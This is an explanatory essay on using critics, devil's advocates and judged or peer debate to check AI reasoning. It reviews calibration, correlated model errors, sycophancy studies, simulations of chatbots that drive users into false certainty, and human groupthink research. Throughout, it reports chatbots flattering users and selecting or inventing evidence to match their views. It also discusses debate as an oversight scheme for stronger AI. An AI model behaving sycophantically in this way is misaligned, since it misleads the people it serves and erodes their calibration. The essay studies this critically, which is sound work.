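# Critics, devil's advocates and debate as checks on collaborative AI reasoning

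## What a critic adds to a line of reasoning

A critic is someone in a discussion whose task is to look for flaws in a claim, whether or not they think it is false. Institutions have long given people this task. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own beliefs. The name comes from an office in the Catholic Church's procedure for making saints. A red team attacks a system, plan or conclusion to find its weaknesses. Psychologists contrast such assigned opposition with sincere (or authentic) dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

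Interest in critics has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now work through problems with these models, and developers have several models work through problems together. One worry is that when nobody argues the other side, the partners become more confident without becoming more correct. Adding a critic is the obvious remedy, and researchers have tested whether it works. Their procedures differ considerably, and in one case different procedures have the same name.

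### Four ways of checking one proof

A student tries to prove that, for any two real numbers x and y, if x² is greater than y² then x is greater than y. Her only step is to take the square root of both sides. The step is flawed, because the square root of x² is x only when x is not negative. The theorem is also false, since for x = −3 and y = 2, x² is 9 and y² is 4, but −3 is less than 2.

She might reread the proof alone and test it with 5 and 3, then 10 and 7. Both pairs work, because she assumes numbers are positive when choosing test cases, just as she did when she made the error. Or she might show the proof to an agreeable friend or chatbot, who calls it neat and offers to tidy the notation.

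She could also give the problem to several models that answer separately, read one another's answers and revise. If one of them thinks of −3, the others can adopt the point, but the model with the right answer may just as well give way to the others. Finally, she could put the proof before a judge, with one side arguing that it holds and an opponent arguing that it does not. The opponent only has to write "x = −3, y = 2". Even a judge who could not have corrected the proof can check that 9 is more than 4 and that −3 is less than 2.

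### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence is the probability that the answerer assigns to being right. Suppose someone gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. Accuracy is 70%, confidence is 90%, and the gap is 20 points. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define overconfidence on a set of questions Q as exactly this gap:

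overconfidence(Q) = conf(Q) − acc(Q)

Here conf(Q) is the average probability a model gives to its chosen answers, and acc(Q) is the share of those answers that are right. A negative result means the model is underconfident.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and it has to hold at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

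P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true answer and P̂ the model's confidence. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. This asks for more than an overconfidence of zero. Imagine 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, with 70% right in each group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the overall gap vanishes, although each group is 20 points out. Researchers therefore often use expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

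ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

In the example it comes to 0.20.

Good calibration doesn't always help catch mistakes. An answerer who states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which 30 are wrong. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) separately measures failure prediction, meaning whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the same answerer had started at 90% confidence, a critic who cast doubt on every answer might lower it to 70%, which would correct the calibration without finding any errors or improving accuracy.

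### The procedures and their names

In self-correction, a model revises its answer on request without seeing anyone else's, much as a student rereads her own proof. Some papers call this reflection.

The agreeable partner may be prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate what its interlocutor says, regardless of truth. Definitions vary somewhat. The popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to favor responses that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the response shifts toward it; and the shift makes the response a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or a doubt unstated. On this account, warmth and genuine agreement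 are harmless in themselves, and "yes, that works" would have been the right reply if the student's theorem had been true.

A model may also make an ordinary mistake and approve the bad proof because it, too, overlooked negative numbers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes sycophantic agreement as echoing a claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise produce. That definition suggests giving the same model the theorem in a fresh conversation, with no hint of what the user believes. If it now produces the counterexample, the user's opinion made the difference. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses a broader criterion. When asked to prove a false theorem, a model counts as sycophantic if it fails to detect the flaw and supplies a proof anyway. Taken alone, that criterion doesn't distinguish deference from inability, though the study also records whether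 the model can solve the original, true version of the problem.

The simplest procedure with more than one model is majority voting, in which the models answer independently, without discussion, and the most frequent answer wins. If three of five models call the student's theorem false, the group's answer is "false", without anyone having to read the counterexample.

In peer debate, which the literature calls multi-agent debate, models respond to one another's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with no judge, in which each model first answers alone. A program then inserts the other models' answers into each model's prompt and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for several rounds. The procedure is open to conformity, which means changing an answer because others give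 a different one and not because of their reasons. It is also open to correlated errors, because models with similar training tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same way. Voting is open to correlated errors too, but not to conformity, since the voters never see one another's answers.

In judged debate, two sides argue for opposite answers before a judge, usually less capable than they are, who decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

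To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a condition called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They intend this as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which raters who cannot tell true from false end up rewarding whatever sounds true. In the student's case, a consultant would defend the square-root step, and if the judge asked whether it holds for every number, the consultant would give a reassuring reply.

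Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its side, to test whether a model can persuade a weaker judge of a wrong answer it already favours. They compare both forms of consultancy with a judge who answers unaided. Forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods may make consultancy easy to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this problem by letting both participants take their own positions. A proposer offers a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and an outside judge rules on it, so the format still counts as judged debate even when the critic sides with the proposer.

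### Why results for one kind of debate do not carry over to the other

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes peer debate from judged debate by purpose. Peer debate aims to produce a better answer, while judged debate aims to help someone assess answers they may be unable to produce or verify alone. A test of peer debate therefore scores the models' final answer, and the relevant baseline is majority voting over a similar number of model responses. A test of judged debate scores the judge's verdict and compares it with the same judge's verdict after a consultancy or with no help.

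Peer debate and judged debate also give models different incentives. If peer debate does no better than voting because models with the right answer abandon it to match the rest, that is little evidence about judged debate, where each debater is assigned a side and loses by conceding. A success would be just as hard to transfer, because models in a peer debate can improve by pooling half-finished solutions, which two opponents have no reason to do. Judged debate can also fail because the judge finds the wrong side more persuasive, which can't happen in a procedure without a judge.

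Proponents of judged debate want to use it to train AI systems as well as to settle particular questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) examines a scheme in which two systems debate during training, a human judges, and the judgment determines the reward. The hope is that honesty will be the winning policy. An experiment in which models that haven't been trained this way swap answers for two rounds has almost no bearing on whether that hope is reasonable.

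### The argument for critics, premise by premise

The case for adding a critic usually runs as follows.

1. Reasoners miss their own errors.
2. A partner who shares their view seldom raises those errors.
3. Reasoners read the partner's agreement as confirmation.
4. Their confidence therefore outruns their accuracy.
5. An opponent exposes the errors.

Each step is plausible, and each could turn out false.

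People commonly overlook their own mistakes, and the student's choice of test cases shows one way this happens. The premise, however, is that authorship itself makes errors harder to see, beyond the difficulty that any reader would have. Evidence against it would be that authors rechecking their work fixed as many errors as fresh readers of equal ability, without spoiling more of what was right. Language models allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can present the same answer once as the model's own and once as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) relies on this comparison. Equal confidence in both cases would count against any special blindness to one's own work.

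A like-minded partner sometimes points out an error, such as forgetting that numbers can be negative, but may also share the blind spot or see the problem and let it pass. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) stresses shared blind spots, noting that agents with the same architecture or training data make correlated errors. Sycophancy is an example of letting a known problem pass. A shared blind spot calls for a different kind of partner, while a plain instruction to look for faults may be enough to make a reticent partner speak up. The premise that like-minded partners report fewer flaws would be wrong if reviewers who believed a theorem flagged as many flaws in its proof as reviewers who doubted it.

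Agreement can reasonably be taken as confirmation in some cases. Du and colleagues motivate peer debate by observing that confidence rises when separate lines of work reach the same answer, and it should if the lines really are separate. The mistake is giving the same weight to agreement that would have come whether or not the answer was right, which *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) calls mistaking agreement for truth. The premise that people and models make this mistake would be weakened by evidence that they discount approval from a partner known to approve of everything, for example if a chatbot's praise left a student no surer than before.

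Even if all three premises hold, overconfidence does not necessarily follow. A reasoner who is initially 60% confident but right 70% of the time would be better calibrated after some encouragement. A partner who misses the deep flaw may still catch an arithmetic error, which would raise accuracy along with confidence. The argument holds only if confidence rises by more than accuracy among people who were not underconfident to begin with. Measuring confidence and accuracy before and after an agreeable discussion could show that this does not happen.

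The argument depends mostly on the claim about opponents, which combines several assumptions. One is that the opponent can find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, in which an opponent can do no better than guess where the false step lies. If the student's proof were four hundred lines long and the theorem had no easy counterexample, an opponent could be sure that something was wrong and still have nothing to show the judge.

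A critic also has to leave sound work alone. The student's theorem is true when restricted to positive numbers, with the same one-line proof. A critic told to object might still insist that taking square roots can reverse an inequality between positive numbers, which is false, and the student might believe it. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) is about this kind of damage. The risk of a net loss is greater when most answers are already right. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a critic who fixes a third of the wrong ones and spoils a seventh of the right ones gains ten and loses ten. If 95 are right, fixing a third of the wrong ones gains about 1.7 answers on average, while spoiling just one in fifty of the right ones loses 1.9. Counting only the errors a critic caught therefore doesn't show whether the critic helped.

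Lastly, whoever decides has to be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge who verifies what the critic says from one who summarises it as testimony. The judge in the student's case can work out (−3)² for himself. If he merely notes that one party objects and the other does not, even a good objection leaves him no better able to decide.

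## How agreement raises confidence without adding evidence

Suppose three models each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly, both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, and all three models choose option A. The probability that A is right is 93% if the models' errors are independent and 70% if they always err together. If their errors partly overlap, it could be 76%.

### Independent and dependent agreement

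Errors are independent when one model's mistake makes another's no more likely. In that case all three models are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. There is no other way to reach unanimity, so

P(A is right | all three choose A) = 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

Now suppose the three always answer alike, as copies of one program would. Anyone who has heard the first answer already knows the other two, so the probability stays at 70%.

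For a case in between, suppose that half the time the three share a single draw, meaning that they all give one answer, which is right with probability 70%. The rest of the time they answer independently. Then

P(A is right | all three choose A) = (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.76

This is much closer to 70% than to 93%. Models that share a draw always agree, whereas models that answer independently all agree only 37% of the time, so unanimity is evidence of a shared draw. Here it raises the probability of a shared draw from 50% to 73%.

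The same calculation for groups of other sizes gives the probability that a unanimous answer is right:

| Models in agreement | Independent errors | Shared draw half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 71% | 70% |

With partial sharing, agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten independent models of this accuracy would all agree less than 3% of the time, so when ten do agree, they have almost certainly shared a draw. A listener who assumed they were independent would be over 99.9% confident in answers that are right 71% of the time.

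### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options), pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picking. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options), they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

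Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

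κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Any two of the three models above would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²) and 79% if they shared half their draws, which gives κ = (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues compute κ from the probabilities that models assign to the options, but it can also be computed from the answers alone.

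They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. κ rose with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Later models have overtaken all of these, and there are few newer measurements. One is a benchmark study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which reports that models that fail a legal question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison with the best model doesn't prove much by itself, because weaker models could outvote it even if their errors were independent. But with independent errors, 15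 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% accuracy by voting.

The models may err together because they learned the same falsehood from similar training data, or because the question has a tempting wrong option that would also mislead people answering independently. None of these figures shows which explanation is right. Either way, the listener should discount the agreement. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since a model with different training may not have learned the falsehood but may still choose the tempting option.

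Shared errors also distort how one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used models as judges and found that each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

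### Approval from a single partner

Unlike a model in a vote, a chatbot replies after the user has spoken, and its reply may depend on what she said. How much its approval is worth follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds (the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, so that 75% is odds of 3 to 1):

odds after approval = odds before × P(approves | claim is right) / P(approves | claim is wrong)

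If a chatbot approves of 95% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones, its approval should raise a user's confidence in a claim from 50% to about 51%. If she believes it approves of only 30% of wrong claims, her confidence will rise to 76%.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Even if the same models approved of every poster who was in the right, their approval would multiply the odds that a poster was in the right by only 1/0.51, or about 2, which raises a probability of 50% to 66%. This calculation assumes the forum's verdicts are correct, and some may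 not be.

Chatbots also supply examples and arguments, which a user may reasonably treat as new evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze the case where a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis and she takes them for an unbiased sample of the world. They prove that her belief after the exchange equals her belief before it, when averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might receive.

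For instance, a user who is 60% sure that hypothesis A is true tells a chatbot A with probability 60% and B otherwise. The chatbot then gives one of two kinds of example. It gives the first kind 60% of the time if she stated A and 40% of the time if she stated B. She sees the first kind with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and her confidence in A rises to 69%. She sees the second kind with probability 0.48, and it falls to 50%. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.60, the same as before. None of these figures depends on whether A is true.

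A quantity with this property is called a martingale, a concept that also appears in the theory of peer debate. A user who keeps receiving examples drawn from A still becomes steadily surer of A, while others become surer of B. In a large population these changes cancel out, so people can become much more certain without being right any more often.

### A simulated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

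*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a long conversation about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The chatbot has real evidence but may choose what to report. In the simulations vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident of this. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. At 70% confidence in safety, she calls vaccines safe 70% of the time.
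2. The bot privately collects two pieces of evidence, comparable to two headlines from the day's news. Each is favourable with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability 1 − π it is impartial and passes on one of the two headlines at random. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing one if necessary.
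4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot is impartial.

The number π is therefore the bot's rate of sycophancy. The bot has no position of its own, so if the user changed sides between rounds, the bot would too.

Each favourable report multiplies her odds on safety by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Twelve more unfavourable reports than favourable ones give odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, that vaccines are dangerous, which makes her 99.2% confident in a falsehood. With eleven more, she would be 98.9% confident.

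Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. With an impartial bot (π = 0), she almost never did. By the standard formula for random walks, the chance is below (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and was about half at π = 1.

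The rise comes from a feedback loop. If p is the user's current belief in the truth, the probability that the next report favours the truth is

0.6 × (1 − π) + π × p

With π = 0.8 and p = 0.5, 52% of reports favour the truth. If a few unlucky reports lower her to p = 0.2, only 28% of further reports do, and if lucky ones raise her to p = 0.8, 76% do. Chance in the first rounds can therefore determine what she ends up believing. At π = 1 the evidence no longer affects the reports, and she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

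A bot that invents claims could mislead people even if it ignored their opinions. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a control bot that makes a random claim with probability π. It also produced false certainty, but significantly less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above 0. At π = 1, its reports amount to coin tosses. In a run of 100 reports, those favoring the false belief lead by twelve at some point about 23% of the time, compared with roughly 50% false certainty under full sycophancy.

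Several assumptions make the simulated user more vulnerable than most people. She has no other source of information and treats every report as a new fact. A conversation counts as a failure once she reaches 99%, even if she later recovers. She also reveals her opinion in every round, and the feedback would stop if she asked a neutral question.

It is also unclear which value of π is realistic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as an order of magnitude, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, the same measurements showed sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases but a change from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. But the simulation holds π fixed, while a real chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, which could make matters worse. *Technological folie à deux* illustrates this with simulated chats in which a user wonders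 whether colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose, and chatbot and user build up each other's suspicions.

### Truthful bots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the chatbot from inventing things made false certainty less common but did not remove the effect of sycophancy. They tested a bot that may report only true evidence but, when sycophantic, picks whichever piece best suits the user. False certainty still rose with π, and it was significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1.

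A bot can raise a user's confidence in a false belief just by selecting which true headlines to show her. When vaccines are safe, each headline is unfavourable with probability 2/5, so an impartial bot gives a user who calls them dangerous an unfavourable headline 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot with two headlines to choose from can do so whenever at least one is unfavourable, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Most of the headlines she sees then support her mistake, even though all of them are true. With ten headlines, the bot would find an unfavourable one 99.4% of the time, so forbidding it to invent headlines would hardly restrain it.

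Another remedy is to warn the user. In further simulations, she knows how a sycophantic bot behaves but not how sycophantic this one is. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her beliefs about vaccines and the bot together in each round. Her rate of false certainty was much lower than the unwarned user's at every π, but it remained significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell from 0.6 upwards because she can recognise a very sycophantic bot and stops learning from it.

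Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge in the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion. In that theory, a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

The warned user's error rate is limited, though. She starts at even odds and reasons correctly about the range of bots she might face, so when she reaches 99% confidence she should be wrong about one time in a hundred. Averaged over all values of π, she therefore becomes certain of the falsehood in at most 1/99 of conversations, or about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to the unwarned user, who reasons correctly from a false picture of the bot. Ideal reasoning therefore protects people on average if they also understand the bot. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small excess would matter at the scale of popular chatbots.

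Combining the remedies did not remove the problem. When the user had been warned, the truthful bot caused false certainty more often than the bot that made things up. At π = 0.2 and above, it also did so significantly more often than the baseline. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for the user to notice.

### Experiments with people

All of this is simulated, and real users may ignore flattery or know better than to trust it. Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people with a version of a classic reasoning task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, stated their confidence in the guess, and received another sequence from a chatbot (GPT-5.1).

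Each group's chatbot had different instructions. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might give 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. A disconfirming chatbot might give 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule. A third group got random even numbers, and a fourth group's chatbot chose sequences by its default behaviour.

Only 5.9% of participants found the rule with the default chatbot, compared with 8.4% with confirming sequences, 14.1% with disconfirming ones and 29.5% with random ones. Yet confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with confirming sequences, while it fell by 20.6 with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. With a chatbot told to be enthusiastic but given no instructions about the numbers, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery alone didn't make the default behaviour worse.

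The results give critics only limited support. Disconfirming sequences lowered confidence sharply but did not lead to significantly more discoveries than confirming ones. Random sequences, chosen without regard to anyone's guess, produced about twice as many discoveries as disconfirming ones. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean better calibration, since a drop of 57 points may be too large when nearly a third of the group has found the rule. A larger share of people dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%).

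The task isolates the choice of examples and leaves out nearly everything else in a conversation. Political discussion is closer to ordinary use. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a standard chatbot, a second with a chatbot told to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

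Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones had the opposite effect. The third experiment tested the effect of providing facts separately from that of simply validating or disagreeing. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This is consistent with the simulation in which a bot misleads with true statements. Participants also regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they did not discount the approval as a well-informed reasoner would.

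However, greater certainty on questions like gun control can't be checked against a correct answer, and the strongest effects came from chatbots that the experimenters had told to validate users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which reviews the study, reports that the standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal conflicts. In two of them, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either supported their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

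Participants who received support rated themselves more "in the right", by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. These effects did not differ significantly when participants were told that a reply came from an AI rather than a person. They were stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective.

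These experiments compared a supportive adviser with a critical one and included no group without advice. The difference in confidence could therefore have arisen because support made people more sure of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. In the live chats, the experimenters had only the participant's account, so they could not establish who had been right.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot, and their results run against the usual worry. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including investment choices, stock-market forecasts and probability problems. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one prompted to be more sycophantic.

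The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, reducing the gap between opposing camps by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Because the two figures are on different scales, they don't show which rose more in percentage points, and calibration could have improved or worsened. The more sycophantic chatbot significantly reduced the benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Sycophancy therefore had the expected effect, but the useful content of the advice outweighed it.

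That may also explain the contrast with the number task. A chatbot can flatter a user working on an investment problem and still help her by correcting her arithmetic. In the number task it could only offer more sequences, and if it chose those to fit her guess, it gave her no useful information to offset the flattery. Agreement probably does the most harm when the user depends on her partner for evidence and the partner selects it to fit what she already thinks.

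### Long conversations

The experiments lasted minutes, while the simulated user went through 100 rounds. The evidence on longer exchanges consists mainly of individual cases. In 2025 Allan Brooks came to believe, through extended conversations with a chatbot, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that the chat transcripts show he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The same happened to Eugene Torres, an accountant who had become convinced he was living in a false universe. Both men resemble the warned user in the simulations, whose suspicion helped but did not always prevent a spiral.

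By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. We can't calculate a rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly, and we can't tell what the same people would have come to believe without a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tend to continue when the chatbot endorses a user's delusion. The endorsement may keep people talking, or the people most absorbed in a delusion may both talk longer and get more endorsement.

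## Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

People in groups can talk one another into false beliefs, and organisations have often responded by appointing someone to object. The Catholic Church did this for the naming of saints in 1587, when Pope Sixtus V established the office of Promoter of the Faith, whose holder became known as the devil's advocate. He was a canon lawyer who looked for flaws in a candidate's character and gaps in the evidence, and argued that the reported miracles were fraudulent. An opposing official, known as God's advocate, argued for sainthood.

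In 1983 Pope John Paul II reduced the power of the devil's advocate and changed the office's role. Canonisations then rose sharply, and he named 482 saints in all, more than any pope before him. But the reform also cut the number of miracles that the Church normally required, put local bishops in charge of the inquiry and shortened the wait after a candidate's death. Any of these changes could have raised the number of saints even with the old advocate still at work. About 340 of the 482 were martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China, whom John Paul II canonised in three large groups. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the Church lowered its standard by sidelining its critic.

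Criticism also continued. An official called the Promoter of Justice now examines the accuracy of each inquiry, and the Church interviewed Christopher Hitchens, an atheist and outspoken critic of Mother Teresa, when it considered her case. To show that the standard fell, someone would have to know how many of the new saints the old advocate would have blocked and how often he would have been right. Nobody can check this because there is no independent record of who deserves sainthood.

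### Groupthink

The modern case for appointing a critic owes much to the Yale psychologist Irving Janis, who developed a theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. The journalist William H. Whyte had coined the word in 1952. Janis used it for cases in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. His main examples were the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor.

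Janis thought that groupthink required a cohesive group that was also under stress or had some fault in its organisation, such as isolation from outsiders or a leader who announced his opinion first. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for consent. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The resulting unanimity is weak evidence because the members haven't reached their opinions independently, and agreement among models with correlated errors is weak evidence for the same reason.

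He recommended that leaders withhold their own views at first, that several groups work on the same problem independently, and that outside experts question the members. He also recommended that every member act as a critical evaluator and that a different person play devil's advocate at each meeting.

In 1993 Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued that research had not convincingly supported groupthink, or the claim that its supposed features lead to bad outcomes. They considered the theory too deterministic. Cohesion, for example, can make criticism easier, because people who have worked together for years may feel comfortable challenging one another. Aldag and Fuller also objected to terms that assume a fault, such as "too few alternatives", and preferred to count the alternatives and see whether the number mattered. Their model adds factors that Janis largely left out, including office politics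 and whether members expect to work together again.

Another weakness of Janis's method is that he started from fiascos, so he couldn't establish how often equally cohesive groups make good decisions. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth gives a figure with a similar problem in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*: the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. That may reflect pressure on the minority, but we would also expect it if the evidence was usually clear and most jurors had understood it. An appointed critic might still help groups even if Janis was wrong about why they fail.

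### Four kinds of opposition

Suppose the managers of a bus company plan to replace all their diesel buses with electric ones within a year.

In devil's advocacy, one manager or a small subgroup attacks the plan, whether or not they agree with it. They might point out that batteries lose range in winter and that the depot's power connection is too small. They don't have to propose an alternative.

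Dialectical inquiry, which goes back to a 1969 study by Richard Mason, requires a rival plan. A second subgroup starts from opposite assumptions, for instance that battery prices will fall quickly, and proposes replacing the buses over six years. The subgroups then debate their assumptions and recommendations. Cosier regards the rival plan as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suggests that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits without one.

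A red team tries to make the plan fail. Its members might simulate a freezing week in February with a power cut at the depot, or play a competitor bidding for the company's routes. The term comes from American military simulations of the early 1960s, in which red represented the Soviet Union. After Israel was nearly taken by surprise in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, its intelligence service set up a unit that always had to present a contrary analysis. The CIA created a "Red Cell" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many companies now hire red teams to break into their computer networks.

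Finally, the depot manager may believe that the plan is a mistake, in which case her dissent is sincere. She may raise the same points about winter and the power connection as a devil's advocate would, but she would also vote against the plan.

A red team can demonstrate its value by breaking into a network, but its value is harder to establish when the target is a plan or an argument. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins finds little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions, though there is some from mock trials and war games. Psychologists and management researchers have studied devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry much more than red teams.

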